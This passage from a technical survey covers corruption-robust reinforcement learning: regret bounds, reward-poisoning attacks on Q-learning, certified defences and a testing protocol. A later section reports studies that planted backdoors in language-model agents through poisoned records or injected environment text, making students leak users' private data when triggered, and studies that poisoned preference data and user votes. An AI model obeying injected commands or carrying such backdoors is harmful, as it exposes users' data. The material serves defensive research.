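Additive bounds are harder to get when there are too many states for a table. Wei and colleagues show that an optimistic learner that uses ordinary least squares and only widens its margin of error can have regret of order √(CT) in a linear problem, even when it knows C. With C = 100 and a million rounds, the corruption term is 10,000 instead of 100. They obtained a regret bound of order √T + C for linear processes, but only with an algorithm too slow to run on large problems.

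In their online paper, Ye and colleagues solve this with the uncertainty weighting described earlier. The learner again works backwards through weighted regressions, but it adds a bonus for uncertainty, whereas the offline version subtracts a penalty. The bonus leads the learner towards unfamiliar states, and the weights stop it from relying too much on the first few records it finds there.

The regret depends on the *eluder dimension* of the function class. This is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which each pair is still informative, meaning that two functions can nearly agree on all the earlier pairs and yet disagree on the next. For linear functions it is about d, and for quadratic functions of d features about d². For linear processes, the regret is of order

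√(T H² d³) + ζHd,

where ζ limits the sum of Bellman gaps at each step and an episode earns at most 1. With a million episodes, H = 20, d = 10 and ζ = 100, the first term is about 632,000 and the second is 20,000. Corruption is therefore the smaller concern in this bound until ζ reaches about 3,200.

This result also covers a strong adversary, but the learner needs ζ, or an upper bound on it, to set the weights. As in bandits, the learner has no guarantee if its guess is too low. Ye and colleagues note that the selection method of Wei and colleagues can remove the need to know ζ, but the combined guarantee covers only weak adversaries.

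### Current rates for corrupted transitions

*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) gives the best known regret bound for tabular processes as √K + Cᴸ + Cᴾ over K episodes, where Cᴸ is the total change to the losses (negative rewards) and Cᴾ is the total change to the transition probabilities. A lower bound matches this rate when regret is measured against the best policy in the clean process. A 2023 result removes the Cᴸ term when regret is measured against the best policy under the corrupted rules.

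Both rates become useless if the adversary controls even one step of every episode, since Cᴾ then grows in proportion to K. Schlisselberg and colleagues therefore study processes in which the adversary sets the transitions at Λ fixed steps and all other steps follow stable rules. When these Λ steps are consecutive, their regret is of order

√( H² K (SA)^(Λ+1) ).

Suppose a clinic sees a million patients for 20 visits each, with ten possible conditions and three doses, and someone may swap every patient's tablets at visit 10. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the loss is 600,000, compared with a maximum possible loss of 20 million. If the tablets may be swapped at two consecutive visits, the bound rises to 3.3 million. With three, it is 18 million, which is barely informative.

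The method separates two quantities. One is how often a policy reaches a state given a particular outcome of the vulnerable step, which is the same in every episode. The other is how likely that outcome was in a given episode, which the adversary controls. If the learner doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, its regret grows like K^(2/3) instead of √K. Regret is measured on the transitions the adversary produced, so low regret doesn't mean that the learner does well in the clean process.

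For fixed but unknown transitions, *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a regret of order U + √(UC) plus a smaller term, where

U = H² S⁴ A (ln T)² / Δ

and Δ is the smallest gap between a best action and a worse one. This grows very slowly with T, but the constants matter. In the clinic, with Δ = 0.1, U is about 23 billion, so a million patients would be far too few for the bound to say anything.

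### Estimating values from one corrupted stream

A simpler task is to estimate the value of a fixed policy while following it. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, consider a single long trajectory in which each reward is false with probability ε, independently of the past. A false reward can be any size. The corruption can't affect the path, but successive clean records still depend on each other, so robust methods for independent samples don't apply directly.

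An adversary can provably make temporal-difference learning, the standard method, converge to any values it chooses. For example, if a state always gives a reward of 1 and the adversary can corrupt a fraction ε = 1 per cent of rewards, replacing each of those with −199 moves the average reward to −1.

The robust version uses a *median of means*. It splits past data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages, so a few blocks with huge false rewards have little influence. A second safeguard limits the update when the median itself looks implausible. The mean squared error is of order τ/T + ε, up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of steps and τ is roughly the number of steps before the state of the process is nearly independent of where it started. With T = 1,000,000, τ = 100 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.01, so more data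 would hardly reduce the error. A lower bound shows that no method can avoid the ε term.

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) applies a similar corruption model to learning the best actions from one stream of data, and allows the false rewards to depend on the history. It assumes that a fixed policy collects the data and sometimes tries every action in every state, so the learner never has to decide where to explore.

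### When a constant fraction of episodes is false

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a stronger adversary. At each step, the adversary sees the state, the action, the clean reward and the true next state, and it may replace the reward and next state with anything. Its only limit is that it can interfere in at most a fraction ε of the episodes.

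Corruption can leave some loss even with infinite data. If rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, every algorithm can end up with a policy that is ε/(2(1 − γ)) worse than the best. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, that gap is 0.1, compared with a highest possible total reward of 20. The proof uses two processes that the adversary can make look identical, although no policy is good in both.

Their main algorithm is the *natural policy gradient*, an existing method that works in rounds:

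1. Run the current policy for a batch of new episodes.
2. Estimate the value of each action by regression on that batch.
3. Raise the probability of actions with high estimates, and lower that of the others.

At the end, the learner randomly picks one of the policies from all rounds. False episodes distort the estimates only in their own round, because the next round uses new data. Each round's contribution to the loss grows with the square root of its corrupted fraction, so the adversary does the most damage by spreading its attacks evenly. If false rewards stay between 0 and 1, the final loss is of order √ε, and the learner doesn't need to know ε.

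For a table of states, the bound is √(Aκε/(1 − γ)⁵), where κ measures coverage and is at best about 1. The bound has no factor for the number of states, but it grows quickly as γ approaches 1. With three actions, κ = 1 and γ = 0.95, the bound is below the maximum value of 20 only if fewer than about one episode in 24,000 is false.

If false rewards can be arbitrarily large, the method needs a filter that removes records with an outsized effect on the regression, and the loss becomes of order ε^(1/4). In simulations with six robots, the attack reversed the rewards in 1 per cent of episodes and multiplied them by up to 64. A standard policy-gradient method failed completely, while the filtered method did about as well as it had without an attack. These learners gathered their own data, so the false rewards could affect their later actions, unlike in experiments on edited logs.

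Both guarantees rely on a *reset distribution*, which lets the learner start episodes in states that matter. In the example with two corridors, some episodes would start inside the room, so an adversary could no longer hide the room by diverting trips to it. For a learner without a reset distribution, the paper offers a version that explores for itself, but this version requires ε as an input and its loss is of order d²ε^(1/7). For d = 10, that is below 1 only if fewer than one episode in 100 trillion is false.

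| Result | When the adversary acts | Corruption cost, simplified | Does the learner need the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Before the episode, knowing the policy | C√T + C² in total | No |
| Wei and colleagues | Before the episode, knowing the past | C in total | No |
| Ye and colleagues, online | After the action | ζ in total | Yes, or an upper limit |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021, bounded rewards | After the action and clean outcome | √(κε) for the final policy | No, but it needs a reset distribution |

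### Is learning from a finished log strictly harder?

In their 2022 offline paper, Zhang and colleagues conclude that robust learning from a log is strictly harder than robust online learning, for two reasons. With partial coverage, the offline learner has to know ε, while the natural policy gradient does not. The unavoidable offline loss also grows with the dimension, as Hdε, whereas the best lower bound they knew for online learning was Hε.

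The first reason reflects a real advantage. In the earlier drug example, all ten results for the new drug could have been false. An online clinic can give the drug to half of its next 10,000 patients. An adversary that falsifies ten more results would then change the recorded recovery rate among those 5,000 patients by at most 0.2 percentage points.

However, the natural policy gradient relies on its reset distribution for this coverage. The two papers define κ differently. The offline κ depends only on whether the log covers the comparison policy's actions, while the online κ depends on coverage of *every* action in the states that the best policy visits. If the reset distribution chose the new drug for one patient in 1,000, the online κ would be 500, and the bound would be too large to be useful. If it chose each drug half the time, an offline log with the same balance would have uniform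 coverage, and the offline learner wouldn't need ε either.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the online result depends on this helper. Without it, the best result they knew tolerated a corrupted fraction of only about 1/√T. The later bound of Wei and colleagues needs no helper or budget, and it is still informative when C is a constant fraction of T. But its full corruption term is SAC times a power of H, so it again depends on the size of the table, and the bound covers only weak adversaries.

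The argument from dimension also depends on the adversary. In a bandit with K arms, a strong adversary can cause regret of order KC, as described earlier, so the dimension factor appears online too. Against a weak adversary, the factor disappears online because the learner can randomise after the adversary has committed. The offline lower bound holds even if the adversary never sees the data, so in this case the online learner is better off.

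A learner that doesn't know the corruption budget must keep exploring to protect itself against a strong adversary. The online clinic, for example, can keep checking a drug that looks worse only by continuing to give it to patients. Zhang and colleagues (2021) evaluate only the final policy, so poor results during learning don't count. If those results do count, the earlier impossibility result for unknown budgets applies.

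## Testing and certifying a learner against an adaptive attacker

A proof covers every attack that satisfies its assumptions, whereas a test covers only the attacks someone tried. Large neural networks rarely meet those assumptions, so testing is often the only option. A test's result depends on when the attack happens, and the usual tests of robust offline learning corrupt the data after it has been collected.

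### What an edited benchmark leaves out

Ye et al. and Xu et al. both tested their methods on finished datasets that they had corrupted themselves. This is a fair test for a database fault, but it can't show how an attack during collection would have changed what the collector did next.

An attacker who acts during collection can keep good behaviour out of the log. For example, ten false rewards kept a learning collector away from the far end of the corridor. An attacker who edits the log after collection would have to overwrite every good episode separately. The attack during collection can also be *black-box*, meaning that the attacker sees what the collector does and changes its rewards without knowing how it learns.

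To measure the harm from an attacker who corrupts data during collection, a tester has to run the collector in a simulator, with the attacker between the environment and the collector. Three logs are useful: one from a clean run, a copy of that log with the attacker's rule applied afterwards, and one from a new run with the same rule applied live. Training the same learner on each log shows how much harm the false records cause and how much more comes from corrupting data during collection. Each attack needs its own collection runs, which is probably why most benchmarks start from finished logs.

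### How large a change it takes to steer Q-learning

*Q-learning* keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward from each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can change the reward by up to Δ at every step, with no limit on the total change. The attacker wants the learner to adopt a particular bad policy, called the target policy. The attack is more successful the fewer steps the learner spends with a policy other than the target.

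If γ is the discount factor, shifting every reward by Δ changes long-run values by Δ/(1 − γ), and no sequence of changes can push the estimates further than that in the long run. To make a worse action look better, the attacker can raise its estimate and lower that of the best action, which closes a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). The learner therefore ends up with the truly best policy whenever

Δ < (1 − γ) × gap / 2,

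where the gap is the smallest difference in value, over all states, between the best action and the next best. This holds even if the attacker sees everything, provided that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks suitably.

The main example is a corridor with a goal at the right end. Each move carries a penalty of 0.1, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall in the leftmost position and move right everywhere else. With five states and γ = 0.9, the gap is about 0.139 and the safe threshold is 0.0069, far less than the penalty for one move. The guarantee also does not cover how much reward the learner loses before it settles.

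### Attacks with and without sight of the learner

A *non-adaptive* attack changes the reward according to a fixed rule that depends only on the state, the action and the next state. Zhang and colleagues construct false rewards that make the target policy optimal and wait for the learner to find it. In the corridor, this attack is certain to succeed eventually if Δ exceeds 0.132.

The wait can be very long because the learner has to visit the left-most position while its policy elsewhere is to move right. It picks a random action 10 per cent of the time, so it moves left in only 5 per cent of steps. Starting next to the goal, the learner takes 20 steps on average to get one position to the left, 420 to get two and about 8,000 to get three. Each further position multiplies the wait by about 19. In simulations with Δ = 0.2, the attack took 9,430 steps on average.

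An *adaptive* attack can also use the learner's current table of estimates. With Δ = 1, the one that Zhang and colleagues designed by hand took 30 steps on average. That attacker could make changes five times as large, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But a larger Δ helped non-adaptive attacks only slightly, while the best adaptive attack took 13 steps at Δ = 1. At Δ = 0.1, the adaptive attacks were no better than the non-adaptive ones.

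The researchers then tested corridors of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states with Δ = 2. The cost of the best non-adaptive attack they found grew roughly exponentially with the number of states, while the cost of the adaptive attacks grew linearly.

Their theory gives the adaptive attack a polynomial cost under two main conditions. The attacker must care about only a few states, because the bound contains the factor

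(number of actions / exploration rate)ᵏ

for k target states. With two actions and 10 per cent exploration, this is 20 for one target state and 3.2 million for five. For grid worlds whose episodes are not too long, the cost is polynomial if k grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. The attacker must also be free to make each change as large as the method requires. In the five-state corridor this takes a Δ of about 1, roughly 145 times the safe threshold.

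The paper proves only an exponential *upper* bound on how long the non-adaptive attack takes. This doesn't rule out a faster fixed rule in general, although the waiting times and experiments suggest there isn't one for the corridor.

### Why the learner's estimates are useful to an attacker

An attacker who can see the table can work out how large a change has to be. Suppose the learner values moving right at 0.5 and moving left at 0.2, and has just moved right. If the clean update would leave the 0.5 unchanged and the learning rate is 0.9, lowering the reward by 0.35 reduces the estimate to 0.185. The learner now prefers to move left, and the attacker can see that it needs no further changes.

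Adaptivity also lets the attacker reward the same move differently as learning progresses. The attacker first makes moving left look attractive, drawing the learner to the far end of the corridor. Once the learner has adopted the bad action there, the attacker makes moving right look attractive everywhere else. A fixed rule can't do both because it always gives the same false reward for the same move.

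The order in which the target states are taught also matters. If the attacker first taught the learner to go right from the second position, the learner would rarely reach the first one. The method therefore begins with the target state furthest from the start and works back, leaving alone the states it has already dealt with.

Finding a strong attack automatically is difficult. Zhang and colleagues also trained attackers with TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, on two corridors and on a ten-by-ten grid with two different targets. The hand-designed attack achieved all the target actions in all four experiments, but TD3 starting from scratch did not do so in any of them. When TD3 started from the hand-designed attack, it improved on it, and in one grid task it cut the time from about 1,000 steps to 500. A tester who ran only the search from scratch would have judged the learner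 much harder to attack than it was.

### A defence trained against its attackers

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) train a learner together with the attackers it defends against. The learner is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Its weights stay fixed once it is in use, and it adapts by reading the record of its own actions and rewards. A false reward in that record can change its next action, so the attack counts as corruption during collection.

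In the bandit experiments, each task lasts 500 steps and has five actions, with average rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The transformer is first trained on many tasks to identify the best action from a record of past rewards. Each of 200 tasks then gets its own attacker, and the transformer and attackers train in alternation. The attackers learn to reduce the clean reward, while the transformer learns to identify the best action from the corrupted record. Training the transformer this way requires knowing the best action for each training task.

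At each step, the attacker's reward replaces the true one with a fixed probability. A non-adaptive attacker adds a set amount to each action's reward, while an adaptive one is itself a transformer that takes the history as input. The table gives the average regret on clean rewards for an attack budget of 3. Choosing actions at random would result in a regret of about 167.

| Steps poisoned | Defence trained against | Regret under non-adaptive attack | Regret under adaptive attack | Regret with no attack |
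|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Non-adaptive attackers | 14.1 | 44.6 | 11.8 |
| 10% | Adaptive attackers | 19.6 | 21.5 | 16.7 |
| 40% | Non-adaptive attackers | 22.8 | 88.1 | 13.8 |
| 40% | Adaptive attackers | 38.0 | 37.1 | 21.3 |

The defence trained on non-adaptive attackers looks excellent when tested only against them. With 10 per cent of steps poisoned, its regret is 14.1 under a non-adaptive attacker and about three times as high, at 44.6, under an adaptive one. The 95 per cent interval for the higher figure is wide (± 17.7) but lies well above 14.1. Training against adaptive attackers removes most of the difference, though it seems to raise regret somewhat when there is no attack.

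Even these figures may be too favourable to the defence. Sasnauskas and colleagues test it on attackers from a different training run, to avoid attacks it saw in training. This shows whether the defence works against unfamiliar attackers, but an attacker trained against the finished defence could do more damage.

Some of their attackers also appear to have been undertrained. Attackers trained for 20 rounds against Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, caused regret of 94 with a budget of 3 but only 65 with a budget of 5. An attacker with the larger budget could have used the attack found with the smaller one, so the search must have missed a stronger attack.

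Random corruption is an even weaker test. With 40 per cent of steps poisoned and a budget of 3, Thompson sampling had a regret of 34 under random shifts and 94 under an attacker trained to exploit it.

### Certificates for stored and streaming data

A *certificate* is a computed bound on the effect of every attack within a given budget, so it doesn't depend on how well someone searched for attacks. The safe threshold for Q-learning is one example.

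Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, certify policies trained on stored trajectories. Their method works as follows:

1. Assign each trajectory to one of, say, 50 groups, using a fixed function of the trajectory's own contents.
2. Train a separate policy on each group.
3. In each state, let the 50 policies vote on the action.

Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one group, so it can change at most one policy's vote. If 35 policies vote to brake and 10 vote to accelerate, 12 such changes can at worst make the count 23 to 22, and the car still brakes. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different groups.

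This certifies single actions. To bound total reward, Wu and colleagues work out which actions an attacker could force in each state, follow every resulting path and take the lowest total as the bound. They assume a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state and run the search on short episodes, such as 75 steps of the video game Breakout.

Voting requires training 50 policies, each on about a fiftieth of the data. In Breakout, the average clean score fell from 98 for one ordinary policy to 60 for the vote, although the ordinary policy's scores varied so much that the true loss is uncertain. In a driving simulator, the vote did not lower the clean score. Pooling votes over the last four states strengthened the certificates in the game Freeway, but it cut the clean driving score from 29 to 13.

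This certificate, like that of Liu and colleagues, covers interference during collection only if the collector follows a fixed policy and every episode starts afresh. Under those conditions, each attacked episode counts as one replacement.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, certify a learner that updates its parameters θ after each new data point. With probability ε, the point comes from an adversary who has seen the whole learning process so far. If ℓ(θ) is the loss that the adversary wants to increase and θ′ denotes the parameters after the next update, the long-run average loss is at most

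max over θ and z of { ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) },

where z is the adversary's point. The analyst can choose the function λ freely, as long as its average stays bounded. Over a long run, the rises and falls in λ cancel, so including them doesn't alter the average loss. A good choice of λ makes the worst single step much less pessimistic.

Suppose a learner estimates a mean by moving a tenth of the way towards each new point. The clean data have mean 0 and variance 1, and 5 per cent of points come from an adversary who can choose any value from −3 to 3. Without an attack, the mean squared error settles at about 0.053. An adversary who always submits 3 raises it to 0.095, and the best certificate with a quadratic λ gives an upper bound of 0.124. The mean squared error under the strongest possible attack is therefore between 0.095 and 0.124.

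Bose and colleagues make the same kind of comparison for image classifiers with 1 to 5 per cent of points poisoned, and none of the attacks they tried exceeded the certificate. They also use certificates to choose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), balancing protection and accuracy on clean data.

The calculation exists only for mean estimation and linear models, and it bounds the long-run average loss, so the loss at any given time can be higher than the bound. The model also assumes that clean points come from the same distribution whatever the learner does. It therefore covers an adversary who reacts to the learner, but not a learner whose mistakes change which clean data arrive next. For a bandit or a robot that explores, this leaves out the main danger of corruption during collection.

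| Certificate | What it guarantees | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Q-learning eventually finds the best policy if each reward change is small enough | The permitted change can be tiny, and early losses have no limit |
| Wu and colleagues | An action stays the same, or total reward stays above a bound, after a limited number of changes to stored trajectories | Dozens of separately trained policies, and sometimes a lower clean score |
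| Bose and colleagues | Long-run average loss stays below a bound under adaptive poisoning of a stream | Mean estimation and linear models only, with clean data that don't depend on the learner |

### A test protocol

1. Attack at the moment the claim refers to. For corruption during collection, rerun the collector with the attacker in place. If the claim covers later editing as well, let one attacker do both within the stated limits.
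2. Give the attacker all the knowledge that the claim allows. If the claim doesn't rely on secrecy, include the learner's code and current estimates. Report black-box attacks separately, since they show what a less informed attacker could do.
3. Fix the budget and its unit before the test, and enforce it as a hard limit. Sasnauskas and colleagues use a penalty for overspending, which an attacker can choose to pay. Unless the claim says that attacks fall at random, let the attacker choose when to spend the budget. Try several budgets, and suspect the search if a larger one does less damage.
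4. Score the learner on clean rewards. Use regret if losses during learning matter, and suboptimality if only the final policy does. Include the score without an attack and the scores of an undefended learner, so that the cost of the defence is visible.
5. Freeze the defence, then train a new attacker against it over many complete runs. Start the search from several places, including hand-designed attacks, and evaluate the strongest attack found on fresh runs. If anyone changes the defence in response, train another attacker.
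6. Where a certificate exists, compare it with the strongest attack. If the attack does more damage than the certificate permits, even after allowing for chance, either the code contains an error or the test has broken one of the certificate's assumptions.

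## Checking pipelines that train language models on collected interactions

Developers often build a cheap AI agent by copying an expensive one. A strong language model, the *teacher*, works through many tasks using tools or a web browser, and the developers train a smaller model, the *student*, to imitate the recorded steps. The teacher is the collector, so anyone who controls a web page or tool that it uses can influence what is logged without access to the log file.

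In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) attacked such pipelines both by adding false records to a finished dataset and by tampering with the environment where the teacher collects its records. In both cases they aimed to plant a *backdoor*, a harmful behavior that appears only when the student encounters a particular text, the *trigger*. In the main experiments, the harmful behavior was sending a user's private data to an outside server.

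### Poisoned records and a poisoned environment

For the first attack on tool use, the researchers started with 4,000 clean records of a teacher handling customer requests for an online shop. They added records in which a harmless-looking trigger comes just before the harmful action, trained the student on all the records, and tested it on 115 new tasks that included the trigger.

The second attack put text in the environment telling the teacher to take the harmful action, rather than editing the dataset directly. Whenever the teacher followed the instruction, the log recorded the action as an example to copy. The later test used the same text as the trigger.

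| Task | What the attacker corrupted | Poisoned records | Share | Harmful action when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Finished dataset | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Tool use | Finished dataset | 80 | 2% | 1% |
| Tool use | Finished dataset | 100 | 2.5% | 97% |
| Tool use | Finished dataset | 200 | 5% | 99.7% |
| Tool use | Environment | 200 | 5% | 100% |
| Web | Finished dataset | 454 | 1% | 99% |
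| Web | Environment | 1,242 | 2.3% | 92% |

The damage jumps suddenly as corruption increases. A tester who stopped at 80 records would have thought the student almost immune. The damage doesn't show in ordinary performance either, since the tool-use student from the poisoned environment completed 44 per cent of tasks, up from 23 per cent before training. The bounds in earlier sections wouldn't help much because they limit the loss of average reward in the clean process, and a backdoor can barely reduce that reward until someone presents the trigger.

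### Whether the timing mattered

The poisoned environment corrupts data during collection, because the collector reacts to false information it sees there. The adversary in Ye and colleagues' model can't write a false action into the log. An adversary who poisons the environment doesn't need to, because it gets the teacher to choose the harmful action, which a student that learns by imitation then copies. Proofs about learning from rewards don't cover this attack on imitation learning.

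The harmful step can also change the rest of the record, since the teacher continues from a history that now includes it. The effect ends with the task, because the teacher doesn't learn between tasks. Filtering probably limits it further. The web pipeline kept only recordings that another model judged to make sense for their goal, so it would often have discarded recordings in which an attack derailed the task. Attacking during collection mainly lets the attacker corrupt the dataset without having access to it.

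The results don't show that corrupting data during collection is more or less damaging than corrupting it afterwards. The two attacks used different triggers, and on web tasks the environment attack used Llama 3.1 8B as the student, while the main results for edited data are for Qwen 2.5 7B. The closest match is tool use with 200 poisoned records and the same student model. The rates there were 99.7 and 100 per cent, so close to the maximum that a difference could hardly show up.

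The injected text is also a command, which some models obey without any poisoned training. The students obeyed it in 17 per cent of tool-use tasks and 41 per cent of web tasks before training, and in 100 and 92 per cent afterwards. The experiment lacks a useful control, a student trained on clean records and then shown the same text. The web student completed only 0.6 per cent of its tasks before training and 16 per cent afterwards, so part of the rise could come from learning to use a browser.

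A controlled test would compare the three logs described in the test protocol, using the same trigger and student for each. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) made a similar matched comparison in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* for models that keep learning during a conversation. They found that this learning raised compliance with harmful requests by 13 percentage points on average.

### How little screening and further training helped

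Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models, which flag unsafe content, over the training data. On the edited web data, the best model caught 7.5 per cent of the poisoned records and wrongly flagged 9.3 per cent of the clean ones. On the tool-use data, the best caught 7.8 per cent of the poisoned records but flagged more than half of the clean ones, because customer conversations contain many addresses and card details.

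Screening did better in one case, where a guardrail called AprielGuard caught 69.3 per cent of the poisoned web records from the environment attack with no false alarms. The other three guardrails caught less than 7 per cent. On tool use, the best detector caught 20.8 per cent of the poisoned records and again flagged about half of the clean ones.

Even AprielGuard would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned web records (the paper gives 372). Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is still enough for an attack, since 225 records had some effect when they edited the web dataset. That's plausible, but the 225 comes from an experiment with a different trigger, and they don't report retraining a student on the filtered data. Such tests are often missing. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and found direct tests for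 only 278 of 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard.

Further training didn't remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues took a student model trained on edited data and trained it further with three passes of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing the task. Task success rose from 35 to 45 per cent, but the rate of the harmful action stayed at 99.6 per cent. The trigger never appeared in this training, and even if it had appeared, the reward would not have penalised the leak.

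Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, got the opposite result for a backdoor that makes a chat model comply with harmful requests. Clean preference training reduced the backdoor's effect to nearly zero, probably because that training favours harmless answers to such requests. The effect returned when the attacker also poisoned the preference data. In one pipeline, poisoning 2 per cent of the refusal examples in the first stage alone, or 5 per cent of the preference pairs in the second stage alone, had almost no effect by the end of training, but poisoning both produced a working backdoor.

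Both of those datasets were complete before training began, so the edits are after-collection corruption. During the second stage, however, the model also writes new responses, and a reward model trained on the preference pairs scores them. Poison in the first dataset can change which responses the model writes. Training therefore includes its own collection step, which the poison can affect even though nobody interferes with that step directly.

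### Preference labels flipped as they arrive

The offline preference methods described earlier start from a finished set of comparisons. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that gathers comparisons as it goes:

1. The learner chooses a policy using the comparisons so far and runs it for one episode.
2. It gives the resulting trajectory a weight.
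3. A person compares the trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory.
4. The adversary sees the person's answer and may flip it, up to C times in K episodes.
5. The learner sees the answer, flipped or not, and updates its estimate of the reward.

A flipped label affects later data here because it changes the estimated reward, which changes the next policy and so the next trajectory that the person judges. The state transitions are assumed to be uncorrupted.

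This is the uncertainty weighting described earlier. The weight is min(1, χ/u), where u is the trajectory's uncertainty and χ is a threshold that the designer sets. Measured relative to the remaining uncertainty, one flip can then shift the estimate by at most χ, and C flips can shift it by at most χC.

The learner has to fix the weight before the label arrives because the proof needs the weighted noise to average to zero given the past. Suppose people prefer a certain trajectory to the reference 60 per cent of the time, and the label is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The noise is then +0.4 with probability 0.6 and −0.6 with probability 0.4, which averages to zero, and multiplying it by a weight chosen beforehand doesn't change that. But if the learner halved the weight of every 0 because such labels looked suspicious, the average would be

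0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12,

and collecting more labels would not remove the bias. An adversary who flips labels could also choose the weights this way. Setting each weight in order of collection also avoids the difficulty noted earlier for finished logs.

Ni and Lai judge a policy by its average reward in the worst fraction α of episodes. Their regret bound, for known transitions and up to logarithms and smaller terms, is

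(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of features and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. With α = 0.2, the focus on bad episodes multiplies the first term by about 2.2 and the corruption term by 5, because the errors from false labels may fall mostly on those episodes.

In a small simulated problem with nine options, 6,000 episodes and 20 flips, the robust method's average regret was between 2,600 and 2,700, depending on the attack, when the learner knew the transitions. A version that allowed for corruption but used no weights had an average regret of about 5,400 to 5,500. A version that ignored corruption could have lower regret than either, but with 80 flips its confidence set did not contain the true reward in any of ten trials, so its low regret came with no valid guarantee. The robust method needs an upper limit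 on C, and nobody has shown how to obtain one for a public feedback button.

### Votes from ordinary users

Some companies retrain deployed models on users' votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the responses, while the model writes the text that goes into the training data. With 200 of 2,000 records poisoned, the model chose a false statement about an invented creature in 51 to 65 per cent of two-option questions, depending on the form of the attack, up from 5 per cent.

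The number of poisoned records mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, the model picked the false option 73 per cent of the time when 100 poisoned records were added to 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34 per cent without poisoning. As a fraction ε of the dataset, the adversary's budget here is about ten times smaller than it would be for the same 100 records in a dataset of 1,000. For feedback data, it seems safer to state the budget as a number of records.

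The effects were much weaker when the model answered freely. It wrote insecure code in 60 per cent of the relevant answers, but false facts and news mostly didn't appear at these poisoning levels. In a preliminary run with 5,000 of 10,000 records poisoned, they appeared in 16 per cent of answers.

In a live service, these votes could affect later data, because the retrained model writes the next responses that people vote on. Hillel and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters for a single round on one poisoned batch of simulated feedback, so they did not test whether the effect would grow or fade over repeated rounds.

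### When deployment changes the next dataset

A setting is *performative* if deploying a policy changes the environment it acts in. For example, a recommender that shows more football may make its users keener on football. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) analyses what happens when developers keep retraining a policy in such a setting and a fraction ε of each round's data is false.

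Within a round, the pipeline fits the after-collection protocol: the current policy produces independent records, the adversary alters some rewards and next states, and the learner retrains. Corruption spreads between rounds because false records change the policy, and the new policy changes the users, so the next dataset is different even if nobody tampers with it. A developer who cleaned only the latest dataset would miss this effect, because its records accurately describe users whom the earlier corruption has already influenced.

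The learner aims for a *performatively stable* policy, which is the best policy for the environment it creates. Stability is a modest goal, since a recommender could be stable after narrowing everyone's tastes. Pollatos and colleagues assume that the environment changes at most in proportion to the change in policy. They also add a penalty strong enough to keep retraining from changing the policy too much in response to the latest data. Each round then brings the policy closer to the stable one, apart from the new error.

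If each round halves the remaining distance and corruption then adds at most 0.1, the distance settles at no more than 0.1 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If retraining didn't shrink the distance, the errors could build up from round to round. In the theorem, the final distance is at most four times the limit on one round's error, and the part of that limit due to corruption is proportional to √ε, where ε is the false fraction. Cutting ε from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would reduce this part tenfold.

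The method averages only the values closest to the median to limit the effect of huge false rewards. In simulations on an eight-by-eight grid with 1 per cent of records corrupted, larger false rewards made the policy vary more from round to round under ordinary averaging but hardly affected the robust version. Both did worse as ε increased. The guarantee requires enough exploration in every round to cover all states and actions, which seems unlikely for a chatbot with millions of users.

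### Web pages changed just before a snapshot

Web text raises a simpler timing problem. Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots, and developers train on those instead of the live site. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently, even if a volunteer reverts the edit minutes later. Using data from 2021 and 2022, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles this way, without accounting for defences such as blocking the attacker's accounts.

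Carlini and colleagues found a related weakness in image datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the pictures. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone who bought one could change what later users downloaded from it. For 60 dollars, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They looked for signs that anyone had done this and found none.

In both cases the attacker benefits from good timing, but the corruption doesn't change later records. A program that saves articles in a fixed order will save the same next article whatever the last one contained. A guarantee for after-collection corruption therefore applies if its other assumptions hold. If the program instead chose pages by following links, an altered page could change which pages it saved next, and this reasoning would no longer hold.

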